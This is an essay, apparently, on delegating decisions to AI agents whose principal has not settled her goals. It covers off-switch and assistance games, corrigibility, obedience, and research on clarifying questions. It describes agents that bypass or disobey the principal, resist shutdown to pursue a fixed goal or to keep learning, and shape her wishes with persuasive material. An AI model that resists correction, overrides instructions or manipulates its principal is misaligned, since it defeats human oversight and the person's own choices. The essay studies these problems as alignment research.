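Holmström's principal delegates one known decision, but "deal with it" covers decisions the woman has not thought of. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out what she would have to believe about the agent to hand over any decision whatever. Their condition has become known as total trust. She totally trusts the agent if, on learning that it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she would expect that quantity to be at least *t* as well:

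E[*X* | the agent expects *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*

For instance, if the agent expects the house to fetch at least $300,000, she must then expect at least that much too. The theorem is that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if this holds for everything she might care about. It assumes the agent shares her goals and faces the same choices she would.

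Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply the theorem to AI and extend it to agents whose values differ from the principal's. Given some technical conditions, a principal should delegate everything only if she would rank the available actions as the agent does once she learned what it believes and values. They conclude that universal delegation requires nearly perfect alignment. A principal who has not decided what she wants cannot check whether she would rank the actions as the agent does, because she has no ranking of her own yet.

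Narrower grants of discretion require much less of the agent. In one of their examples, a principal who thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. Her agent will put the chance at 60 per cent if rain is coming and at 40 per cent if it is not. She knows that the agent is underconfident in this way, so hearing "60 per cent" would make her certain of rain, and she would pay 0.9 for a ticket that the agent would refuse at that price. She should still let the agent decide, because at any price it will do at least as well as she would without its information.

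Expertise does not always make up for different values. In another of their examples, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, and if she opens it she gets 2 on average. Bob can find out one amount that the box does not contain, but his own payoff from opening it is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability. Letting him choose would bring her 2.33 on average if he shared her payoffs, but with his actual payoffs it brings her about 1.92. She should therefore keep the decision, because his misalignment lowers her average by 0.42, while his information raises it by only 0.33.

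Herrmann and colleagues also count an agent's reach, meaning the choices it can access. Suppose Alice can face any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and would decline the last, leaving her with 0. Bob can face the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If each person's boxes are equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9, though they reason identically and want the same thing. An AI agent that can contact every estate agent in the county overnight has a similar advantage. Greater reach can also give an agent access to worse options, such as a binding sale the woman could not have arranged by herself.

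A principal who doesn't know whether an agent is aligned can limit how much the agent affects. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a treatment that helps 40 per cent of patients, where a correct treatment is worth 1 and a needless one −1. The designer gives an AI an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks it how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, for a payoff of 0.4. At worst, nobody in the larger group needs treatment, but a hostile AI reports that two thirds of them do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the lie is consistent with what the designer already knows. The designer then treats the whole larger group, for a payoff of −0.6. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get zero.

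When a designer trusts an AI only partly, Fudenberg and Liang recommend giving it attributes that pick out rare groups. If the designer knows that only a quarter of patients need treatment, an attribute that separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest means the AI can cause needless treatment for at most that 1 per cent. The same reasoning supports giving a new agent full discretion on the first day over a small part of a job, such as the garden or the contents of the attic.

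### Unknown circumstances and unsettled goals

Holmström's principal knows how likely each state is, but not which one has arisen. Two teams independently dropped that assumption in September 2026, one of them in *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026). In November the teams merged their work in *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their principal knows the range of possible states but not the odds, so she judges each rule by the worst loss it could cause.

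Not knowing the odds strengthens the case for broad discretion. If the principal in the repair example judges each rule by its worst case, her best fixed rule is to grant full discretion when *b* is at most ½ and otherwise to set the amount at ½ herself. Her loss under full discretion is never more than *b*², while her loss from fixing the amount at ½ can reach ¼. Caps no longer help, because an agent with any useful room to respond to the facts will, in some state, exceed what she wants by at least *b*. At a bias of 0.3, full discretion was a little worse than guessing when every state was equally likely, but its worst-case loss is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for her guess.

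Choosing the limits partly at random does better still. The best rule that He and colleagues found always permits one low default action, forbids anything slightly above it, and sometimes permits a higher range whose ends vary at random. They compare it to a dean who lets a department offer a standard salary or, for an exceptional candidate, a salary in a much higher range. By their formula, the worst-case loss falls from 0.090 to about 0.081 at a bias of 0.3 and hardly changes at a bias of 0.1.

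Neither paper covers a principal who has not decided what she wants. In the merged paper, her ideal action is the state. McGovern and colleagues let her ideal action depend on the state in more complicated ways, but she still knows how it depends on the state. He and colleagues also consider a principal who is unsure how biased the agent is, but she is then uncertain about the agent's preferences, not her own.

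An unsettled goal is easy to add to the repair example. Suppose the amount of work the woman will turn out to have wanted is θ + *e*, where *e* depends on whether she comes to see the place as a home. Nobody can observe *e* today. It averages zero, has variance *v* and is independent of θ. For any amount of work *a* chosen today, by her or by the agent,

E[(*a* − θ − *e*)²] = E[(*a* − θ)²] + *v*

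If *v* is 0.05 and the bias is 0.1, the three losses in the table rise from 0.083, 0.010 and 0.0087 to 0.133, 0.060 and 0.059. Each rises by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. Defenders of early discretion are therefore right that the principal's indecision gives her no reason to take the choice back from the agent and make it herself this afternoon, because she doesn't know *e* either.

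But the extra loss of 0.05 is almost six times the loss from delegating to a capped agent when her goal is settled. She could try to avoid this extra loss by waiting to learn *e*, which is worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than 0.05 times her chance of learning it in that time. She could also let the agent start on work that it can easily change later. An unsettled goal is therefore a reason to wait or act reversibly rather than make an irreversible choice today, whoever makes that choice.

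A defender of discretion might reply that θ can stand for anything the principal doesn't know, including what she will want. This is mathematically valid if the agent can observe θ. When the principal has a goal she hasn't yet discovered, the agent may have useful evidence about it. If it had worked for many people who inherited houses and could predict half the variance in *e*, letting it use that knowledge would reduce her loss by 0.025. But if she hasn't formed a goal, there is nothing to observe yet, and the agent can only forecast what she will come to want.

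Economists have modelled delegation with changing tastes, but the agent was the principal's own later self. Fudenberg and Liang cite 2006 work by Amador, Werning and Angeletos on a person who limits her own future spending, even though the limits make it harder to respond when her tastes change. The later self knows those tastes when it chooses, whereas an AI agent that renovates the house this month has to choose before the woman's later self can tell it anything.

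## The case for an agent that treats the goal as unknown

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would change what an agent is trying to do instead of setting its limits from outside by granting or withholding authority. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that it is a mistake to give a machine a definite objective. On his view, broad discretion is safe if the agent is uncertain about what its principal wants, because it then has a reason to ask permission and to let her stop it.

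*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates the proposal as three principles. The agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. If the woman with the inherited house told such an agent to "deal with it", the agent would treat her instruction as one piece of evidence about what she wants, along with her questions about the neighbours and the fact that she has kept her aunt's piano. It would not turn the instruction into a target such as a sale.

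### Why a fixed goal gives an agent reason to resist

An agent is corrigible if it lets its principal correct, redirect or stop it. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, quote their requirement that such an agent preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down. The agent should also have no incentive to resist them.

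A fixed goal gives an agent a reason to avoid correction. Suppose the agent's goal is to sell the house by June, and in May the woman decides to live there. Accepting her new instruction would mean failing at its only goal, so the agent would do better to sign the contract before she can tell it to stop. It needs no survival instinct to behave like this. Russell makes the same point with a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

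Delegating early makes the problem worse, because a goal that someone sets before deciding what they want is more likely to need correcting. With the odds used so far, an agent with the fixed goal of renovating has a 40 per cent chance of pursuing something the woman will come to oppose.

Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept being switched off and otherwise behave as before. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best Soares's group could get was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted an agent with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

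### The assistance game

Russell's group expresses the three principles as an assistance game, in which an agent maximises a person's reward without being told what that reward is. In the definition that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give, chance first draws a starting state and a set of parameters θ that encode the goal. The person sees θ and the agent does not. At each step both of them act, both receive the same reward, and the state changes. Together they try to maximise

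E[ Σ γ^(*t*−1) *R*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ) ]

where *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *h*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the person's action and the agent's, and *R* is the reward they share. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The agent can use everything that has happened so far, so it has to work out θ from what the person does.

This reverses Holmström's model of delegation, in which the agent had the private information and a bias. Here the principal has the private information, and the agent has no bias because the designers gave both players the same reward.

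The definition fits an unstated goal well, because the woman knows θ and just hasn't mentioned it. It fits an undiscovered goal less well, because θ exists but she doesn't know it either. In one variant, the assistive bandit, the person learns θ by trying things. If she hasn't formed a goal, there is no θ, although the definition assumes that one has been drawn at random.

### The off-switch game

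Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to a single proposed action, which for the house can be the renovation. Call its worth to the woman *U*. She knows *U*, and the agent has only a probability for each value it might take. The agent moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act at once, bypassing her, which brings her *U*.
2. It can tell her what it proposes and wait. She then allows the action, for *U*, or switches the agent off, for 0.
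3. It can switch itself off, for 0.

With the earlier payoffs, renovating is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, so acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent defers to a woman who knows her own mind, she allows the renovation when she wants to keep the house and stops it when she does not. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. (Full knowledge was worth 10 in the earlier example because the agent could also sell. In this game a refusal leaves the house as it is.)

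The theorem covers any principal who is rational, meaning that she allows an action exactly when it is good for her. Deferring to her is never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain over the next best move is

Δ = min( E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) )

The first term is the value of the good actions she would have allowed, which the agent would lose by switching itself off. The second is the harm she prevents by stopping bad ones. For the house these are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4, which is the gain from deferring rather than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this reasoning matches the theorem that free information never has negative value.

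Even a confident agent will defer on these terms. If it were 99 per cent sure that she wanted the renovation, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. But deferring helps only if her choice carries information about *U*. If lightning might trip the switch, or if she pressed it at random, waiting would be worth between 0 and 2, and the agent would do better to act.

The gain also depends on questions barely reducing the principal's payoff. If each one lowers it by 1, as in the earlier example, an agent that is more than 90 per cent sure should stop asking, even if she is never wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when messages reduce the payoff, an agent with no uncertainty always bypasses its principal. It concludes that a principal who values her power to stop the agent should not penalise it for consulting her.

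An agent that is certain of *U* will defer only to a principal who never errs, because any mistake she made would override what it already knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car, unlike the toddler, knows what it should do.

### When she does not know the answer

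A woman who has not decided what to do with a house may give the wrong answer when the agent asks, which weakens the argument for deferring to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) considers a principal who is right only some of the time. If her answer is right with probability *a*, a deferring agent renovates correctly with probability 0.6*a* and wrongly with probability 0.4(1 − *a*). Deferring is then worth 6*a* − 4(1 − *a*), or 10*a* − 4. Renovating without asking is worth 2, so deferring is at least as good only when *a* is 0.6 or more. If her answer is no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth 1, and an agent whose only aim is to serve her will start the renovation without asking.

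When the principal has not yet formed a goal, an answer is "right" only if it matches what she later comes to want. The game does not establish how often real approvals meet that standard, which is an empirical question.

Wängberg and colleagues also allow her accuracy to differ between good and bad proposals, so it matters which mistakes she makes as well as how many. If she has probability *g* of approving a renovation she would want and probability *h* of refusing one she would not, deferring is worth 6*g* − 4(1 − *h*).

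| How she answers | *g* | *h* | Worth of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows her mind | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Refuses unless sure, and is sure of half the good proposals | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Approves everything | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Acting at once is worth 2, so the agent gains nothing by deferring to a principal who politely approves everything. Deferring to a half-decided principal can still be worthwhile if she refuses whenever she is unsure and recognises at least a third of the renovations she would want. If her goal is wholly unformed, she is never sure, and no way of answering makes deferring better than acting at once.

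Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a fallible principal, but theirs errs mostly when little is at stake. The woman can tell the agent at once whether she likes a doormat but has no idea whether to keep the house, so she probably errs mostly when a lot is at stake.

It would help her to be able to say "not yet", which the game doesn't allow. If waiting a month again lowers the payoff by 2 and settles her mind with probability *r*, then waiting is worth 6*r* + 2(1 − *r*) − 2, or 4*r*. This is better than acting at once when *r* is above one half. An agent that treats the goal as unknown could work this out itself, but only if its designers had told it that some goals take time to form.

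### Obedience to someone who changes her mind

An agent that infers what people want will sometimes disobey them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a principal who knows θ and gives an order at each step, which the agent may follow or ignore. It compares a blindly obedient agent with one that estimates θ from all the orders so far and does whatever is best on that estimate. If the second agent averages correctly over its beliefs, it never does worse in expectation than the obedient one. Blind obedience is optimal only when the principal is perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, the inferring agent became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. When the principal made more errors, the agent learned more slowly but eventually gained more by ignoring some orders.

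This is less reassuring when the goal is still forming. Suppose each of the woman's orders matches what she wants with probability 0.8, and the agent starts with the usual 0.6 probability that she wants the renovation. After three orders that suggest she is keeping the house, the odds rise to 96 to 1. If she then tells the agent to stop, they fall to 24 to 1. The agent is still 96 per cent sure that she wants the work done, so it carries on against her instruction.

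That would be correct if she had misspoken. But she may have spent a week in the house and changed her mind, or decided for the first time. Milli and colleagues treat θ as fixed, so an agent built on that assumption can only explain her new order as a mistake. If its designers allowed for θ to change, it would give her latest order more weight than her earlier ones.

Milli and colleagues found that an agent whose model omits something the principal cares about obeys less than it should, and may do worse than a blindly obedient one. An agent whose model includes irrelevant factors obeys more than it should. For now, they advise designers to make agents err towards obedience. An agent that estimates θ by picking the value that best explains its orders should nearly always obey the first one. If it disobeys that order, its model may be missing something. When the goal is unformed, the model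 probably is missing something, because the woman's decision may end up depending on a friendship with a neighbour she has not yet met.

### Facts that only the agent has

In the original off-switch game, the principal knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side only part of the facts and finds that an agent should sometimes bypass even a perfectly rational principal.

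In their example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is written for version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

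If the agent always asks, the user can judge only by the version. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the user refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because whether it asks now depends on whether the code is old or new, which the user cannot see.

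Garber and colleagues proved that if the principal knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always defer without loss. If the agent knows everything the principal knows, it loses nothing by never deferring. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the principal more information or the agent less can make the agent defer less often, so the obvious ways to increase deference may reduce it. But if the agent can tell the principal everything it has seen, it can leave every decision to her without loss.

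The second result is a problem for an undecided principal. She would normally know her own wishes best, but if her goal is unformed, she may know nothing about her future wishes that the agent doesn't also know. If so, the agent loses nothing by never consulting her. Consulting her helps only if she has some private hint, such as how she felt when she first unlocked the door, that the agent can't learn any other way.

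### Options the principal cannot rank

In Benavoli and colleagues' signalling version of the game, the principal first sends the agent a set of her choices between pairs of options. She sometimes picks the worse option when the two are close in value. The agent estimates her utility from these choices and then acts, defers or does nothing. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, an agent that kept only a best estimate of her utility never deferred, while agents that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

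Their later paper considers a principal who makes no mistakes but has two conflicting utilities. Suppose the woman scores the renovated house 10 as a home and 2 as an investment, and the house as it stands 2 as a home and 6 as an investment. Neither option is better on both counts, so if the agent insists on an answer, she has to weigh one score against the other, and she has no settled weight to use. On Monday she weights them equally, so the renovation wins by 6 to 4 and she says yes. On Friday she gives the home score a weight of 0.3 and the investment score 0.7, so the house as it stands wins by 4.8 to 4.4 and she says no.

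Benavoli and colleagues proved that a rational person forced to choose between options she cannot compare appears to make errors. An agent with no uncertainty about her utility will then never defer to her. It will attribute Friday's refusal to confusion, although she was only answering a question that had no single answer. They add that the preference data used to train language models usually has the same defect, because annotators must pick one of two responses and cannot call them incomparable.

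The proposed remedy is to let the principal say that she cannot rank the options. The agent then scores each move separately on each of her utilities, and counts one move as better than another only if it dominates on those scores. If the principal is rational, no other move beats deferring to her, whether or not the agent is uncertain. This result is weaker than the original theorem, in which deferring was the best move, because the agent now takes no action when neither option beats the other. The principal likewise keeps things as they are unless a proposal is clearly better.

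Of the models, this one comes closest to an unformed goal, and it lets the woman send an honest answer. It still assumes that she has two complete scales and lacks only a way to combine them, but someone who has never lived in the town may not yet know how she would score the house as a home. Leaving things as they are is also a poor default when the house has a leaking roof.

### When the agent has learned all it can

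The best-known objection to Russell's proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who call it the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned everything it can.

In the renovation example, let *p* be the agent's probability that she wants the work done, at least one half, and let *a* again be the chance that her answer is right. Acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* + *a* − 1), so deferring is at least as good only while *a* ≥ *p*. As the agent learns, *p* rises, and when it passes *a* the agent no longer has a reason to consult her.

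That would do no harm if the agent had learned the right thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which quotes both sides of the dispute, describes an agent whose only theories are that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Its programmers see the first blue paperclips and try to switch it off. Russell's side expects the agent to let them, because the programmers know which theory is true. Yudkowsky's side replies that the agent would do better to refuse, keep studying people until it knows which of the three they want, and then make that. Because the agent can foresee this, it has a reason to resist from the start.

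Russell answers that the agent in this story is certain of something false, since it gave every other human wish a probability of zero. If it gives the truth some probability, it will keep asking permission and acting cautiously while there is more to learn. He adds that a small error would be tolerable, because an agent that brought people 99.9 per cent of what they wanted would probably still do far better than they could unaided. Russell says the game already covers an agent that refuses to be switched off and only keeps watching, since watching is itself an action that people may want to stop, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

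Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops looking for evidence once more evidence isn't worth the effort, which can happen well before the agent is certain. He also expects any rule we can now write for learning human values to settle on something far from those values. The post concludes that the two disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. Russell's tolerance of small errors is easier to accept for a task like the house, because a kitchen with small mistakes is still usable. But whether the errors are small depends on whether the designers considered roughly the right possibilities.

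When the goal is unformed, the agent cannot finish updating, because some of the facts it needs do not exist yet. *p* stays near 0.6 however long it studies her letters and bank statements. This uncertainty is not enough to guarantee deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace deference to both the agent's uncertainty and its belief that the principal chooses well by her own preferences, and here the agent has no grounds for thinking she knows better. If *a* is 0.5, it acts without her even though it is barely surer than she is.

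Her reliability should improve, though, and *a* may be close to 1 once she has lived in the house for a summer. An agent that expected this would have a reason to postpone the renovation and keep its off switch working until then. The case for treating the goal as unknown is therefore strongest if the agent also expects its principal to know more later.

### How far researchers can solve these games

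Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. A person builds a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, using ten types of block, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The pair gains a point for each correct change to the grid and loses one for each wrong change.

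An assistant trained with PPO, a standard method, learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. The new method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated person on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

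| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections too. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

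Yudkowsky's side had also objected that nobody knew how to put uncertainty about goals into a modern AI system, and Russell had replied that this was true of deep learning systems at most. AssistanceZero is a deep learning system, so the objection is now weaker. But its designers listed the possible goals in advance, as arrangements of blocks, wrote the scoring rule by hand, and gave the simulated person a finished plan. A player with no plan might put up a wall just to see how it looked, and an assistant trained on people with plans would probably take the wall as a clue and start building the other three.

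The evidence for *AssistanceZero* is experimental and comes with no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. In its version of the game, a person and an assistant play many rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. The methods are compared with the best fixed pair of strategies that could have been chosen in hindsight. Over enough rounds, their average reward is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of that pair's average. If the best pair averages 0.8 a round, the guaranteed average is about 0.51.

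They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Learning can also be slow, because the average shortfall from the guaranteed level shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the two sides agree beforehand on a shared code for their strategies. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a learning algorithm, which few people choosing a kitchen will do.

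Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the person's preference change from round to round, which makes their model more realistic for an undecided principal than one with a single fixed θ. But the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

People who have not settled on a goal often form one partly in response to what the agent showed them in earlier rounds. The agent may also gain by shaping that goal. Suppose it sends the woman a brochure of beautifully restored kitchens, and the chance that she will want to keep the house rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The expected value of renovating then rises from 2 to 8 before any work begins. An agent that scores itself by whatever she ends up wanting would count the brochure as a success, whether it helped her discover that she wanted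 to keep the house or persuaded her to want that.

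## The case for asking first

The agent could ask the woman whether she wants to keep the house before sending her any brochures. People who favour asking first accept giving an agent discretion, but only once it has cleared up the points its next step depends on. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, compare this to how an experienced engineer handles a vague specification, settling what they can alone and asking about the rest before spending hours on one reading. If the principal has an answer ready, asking delays the work by a minute, while withholding authority might delay it by months.

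### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes some of the principal's attention, so an agent needs a way to choose among them. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a standard rule from decision theory. For each question the agent might ask,

net value = (expected payoff after hearing the answer) − (expected payoff of acting now) − *c*

where *c* is the cost of asking, and the agent takes whichever action looks best in each case. It asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs and calculates again. Once no question has a positive net value, it stops asking and acts.

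Suppose the agent could ask the woman whether she likes the garden. A yes would raise the chance that she wants to keep the house from 0.6 to 0.7, and a no, which is equally likely, would lower it to 0.5. With the payoffs used so far, selling is the better choice only if that chance is below one third. The agent would therefore renovate whatever she answered, and asking would only lower the payoff by 1.

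Asking whether she could do her job from the town is more useful. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that she will say yes, and that a yes would make it 90 per cent likely that she wants to keep the house, while a no would make it 15 per cent likely. The agent would renovate after a yes, with an expected value of 8, and sell after a no, with an expected value of 4. The average is 6.4. Subtracting 1 for the question leaves 5.4, which is 3.4 more than the expected value of acting at once.

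A question can also reveal a lot about someone without helping the agent decide what to do for them. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller needs to arrive would help the agent choose, while asking which airline they prefer would only tell it something new about them.

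The rule also favours asking in more cases as the stakes rise. Asking the woman directly was better than acting at once if the chance of a true answer exceeded one eighth. If every payoff were ten times as large and a question still lowered the payoff by only 1, that threshold would fall to one eightieth. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's clarifying questions in a similar way, using the regret they would expect from acting without an answer.

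### Training an agent to ask

An agent rarely knows these probabilities, so Huang and colleagues estimate the value of a question by trying it. They pause a simulated conversation in which the user has a fixed, hidden goal, then run it forward several times. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something else. If the first group scores 0.7 on average and the second 0.5, the question was worth 0.2 to that agent. The scores already include any penalty the test imposes for asking.

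Huang and colleagues use those differences to train a small model, called the controller, to predict a question's value from the conversation alone. They use the same runs to train the agent to choose better questions and use the answers better. As the agent improves, answers may become more useful to it, or it may learn to do without them, so they keep measuring the differences and retraining the controller. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value, and the agent asks it only if that value is above zero.

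Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded on 63.7 per cent of travel-planning tasks when trained in this way, compared with 50.5 per cent for the best rival method and 26.7 per cent for the same model without this training. Guiding the training by how much each answer revealed about the user did worse than no guidance in two of six settings, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

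Other researchers do reward agents for the information they gain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a question by how much its answer raises the probability a model assigns to the user's true goal. They trained a small model to ask questions for an agent that handles retail and airline requests. Before training, the small model asked about four questions per task, and the agent's success rate fell from 15.4 to 14.9 per cent. After training, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8 per cent.

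*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) combines a similar reward with penalties for asking about a clear request and for not asking about an ambiguous one. In the main test, on questions about financial tables, the trained model asked about 87 per cent of the ambiguous requests but also about 26 per cent of the clear ones.

All three methods need a right answer during training. Deng and colleagues have to write down the user's true goal before they can calculate the reward, and Huang and colleagues hold the goal fixed while they compare runs. Neither is possible if the user has not yet formed a goal. An agent trained this way learns from users who already know what they want, even if they reveal it only when asked the right question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method with real users or with goals that change.

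### What developers tell their models

The developers' published guidance largely leaves the model to judge whether to ask. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This resembles the value-of-information rule, because the model doesn't need to ask about an action that would be right on every plausible assumption. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version listed stating assumptions and asking questions as a guideline, the kind of instruction that context can most easily override.

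Anthropic's constitution for Claude also asks it to judge when to proceed and when to stop for human input. Waiting can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. An agent that followed this advice would clean the woman's house while it waited for her reply, but would not list it for sale.

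### When to ask, and what to ask about

How long an agent can work before an answer loses its value depends on what information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 tasks with some of the information removed. The agents could not ask for it, but the researchers supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions that the agent normally needed with full instructions. They did more than 6,000 runs, with up to four models on each of three benchmarks. For two of those benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair), the table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

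| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input data, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but learning it after 70 per cent no longer helped. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10 per cent means after the first or second action. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal helped even at 90 per cent. On the third benchmark, which consists of office tasks, agents failed so often that timing made little visible difference. Each column of the table rests on fewer than 30 model-task pairs, so the very short window for learning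 the goal on MCP-Atlas does not establish a general rule.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much of the work already depends on the missing information. If *C* is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on it, then

value of an answer now ≤ value of an answer at the start × (1 − *C*)

If 40 per cent of the agent's work so far depends on the woman keeping the house, hearing her decision now is worth at most 60 per cent of what it would have been worth at the start. Cleaning does not depend on her decision, so it does not reduce that value.

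When the models could choose whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions each on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An answer about the goal is most useful at the start of the job, but that is also when an undecided principal is least able to give one.

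A principal who hasn't decided what she wants may still be able to answer questions about the facts. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from reports of software faults and ran a coding agent on 700 of the resulting tasks. Its success rate fell from 43.8 per cent with the full reports to 23.7 per cent. They also estimated how strongly each kind of information predicted success. Details of the error were the strongest predictor (0.183 on their scale), followed by how to make the repair (0.098) and the software's version and settings. How the software should behave scored lower (0.057). The ranking is only indicative because the margins of error overlap.

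They also compared questions a user could probably answer with ones a user could not. Somebody reporting a fault can usually say which web address appears in the error message, but not which part of the program's internal error handling failed. A small model they trained to ask relevant, answerable questions helped the agent as much as GPT-5 did, while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. The woman can likewise say when her lease ends or whether she needs money by spring, even if she cannot say what she wants to do with the house. But her answers only narrow down what she may come to want, whereas a software fault has a correct repair that facts help an agent find.

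### Asking too little and too much

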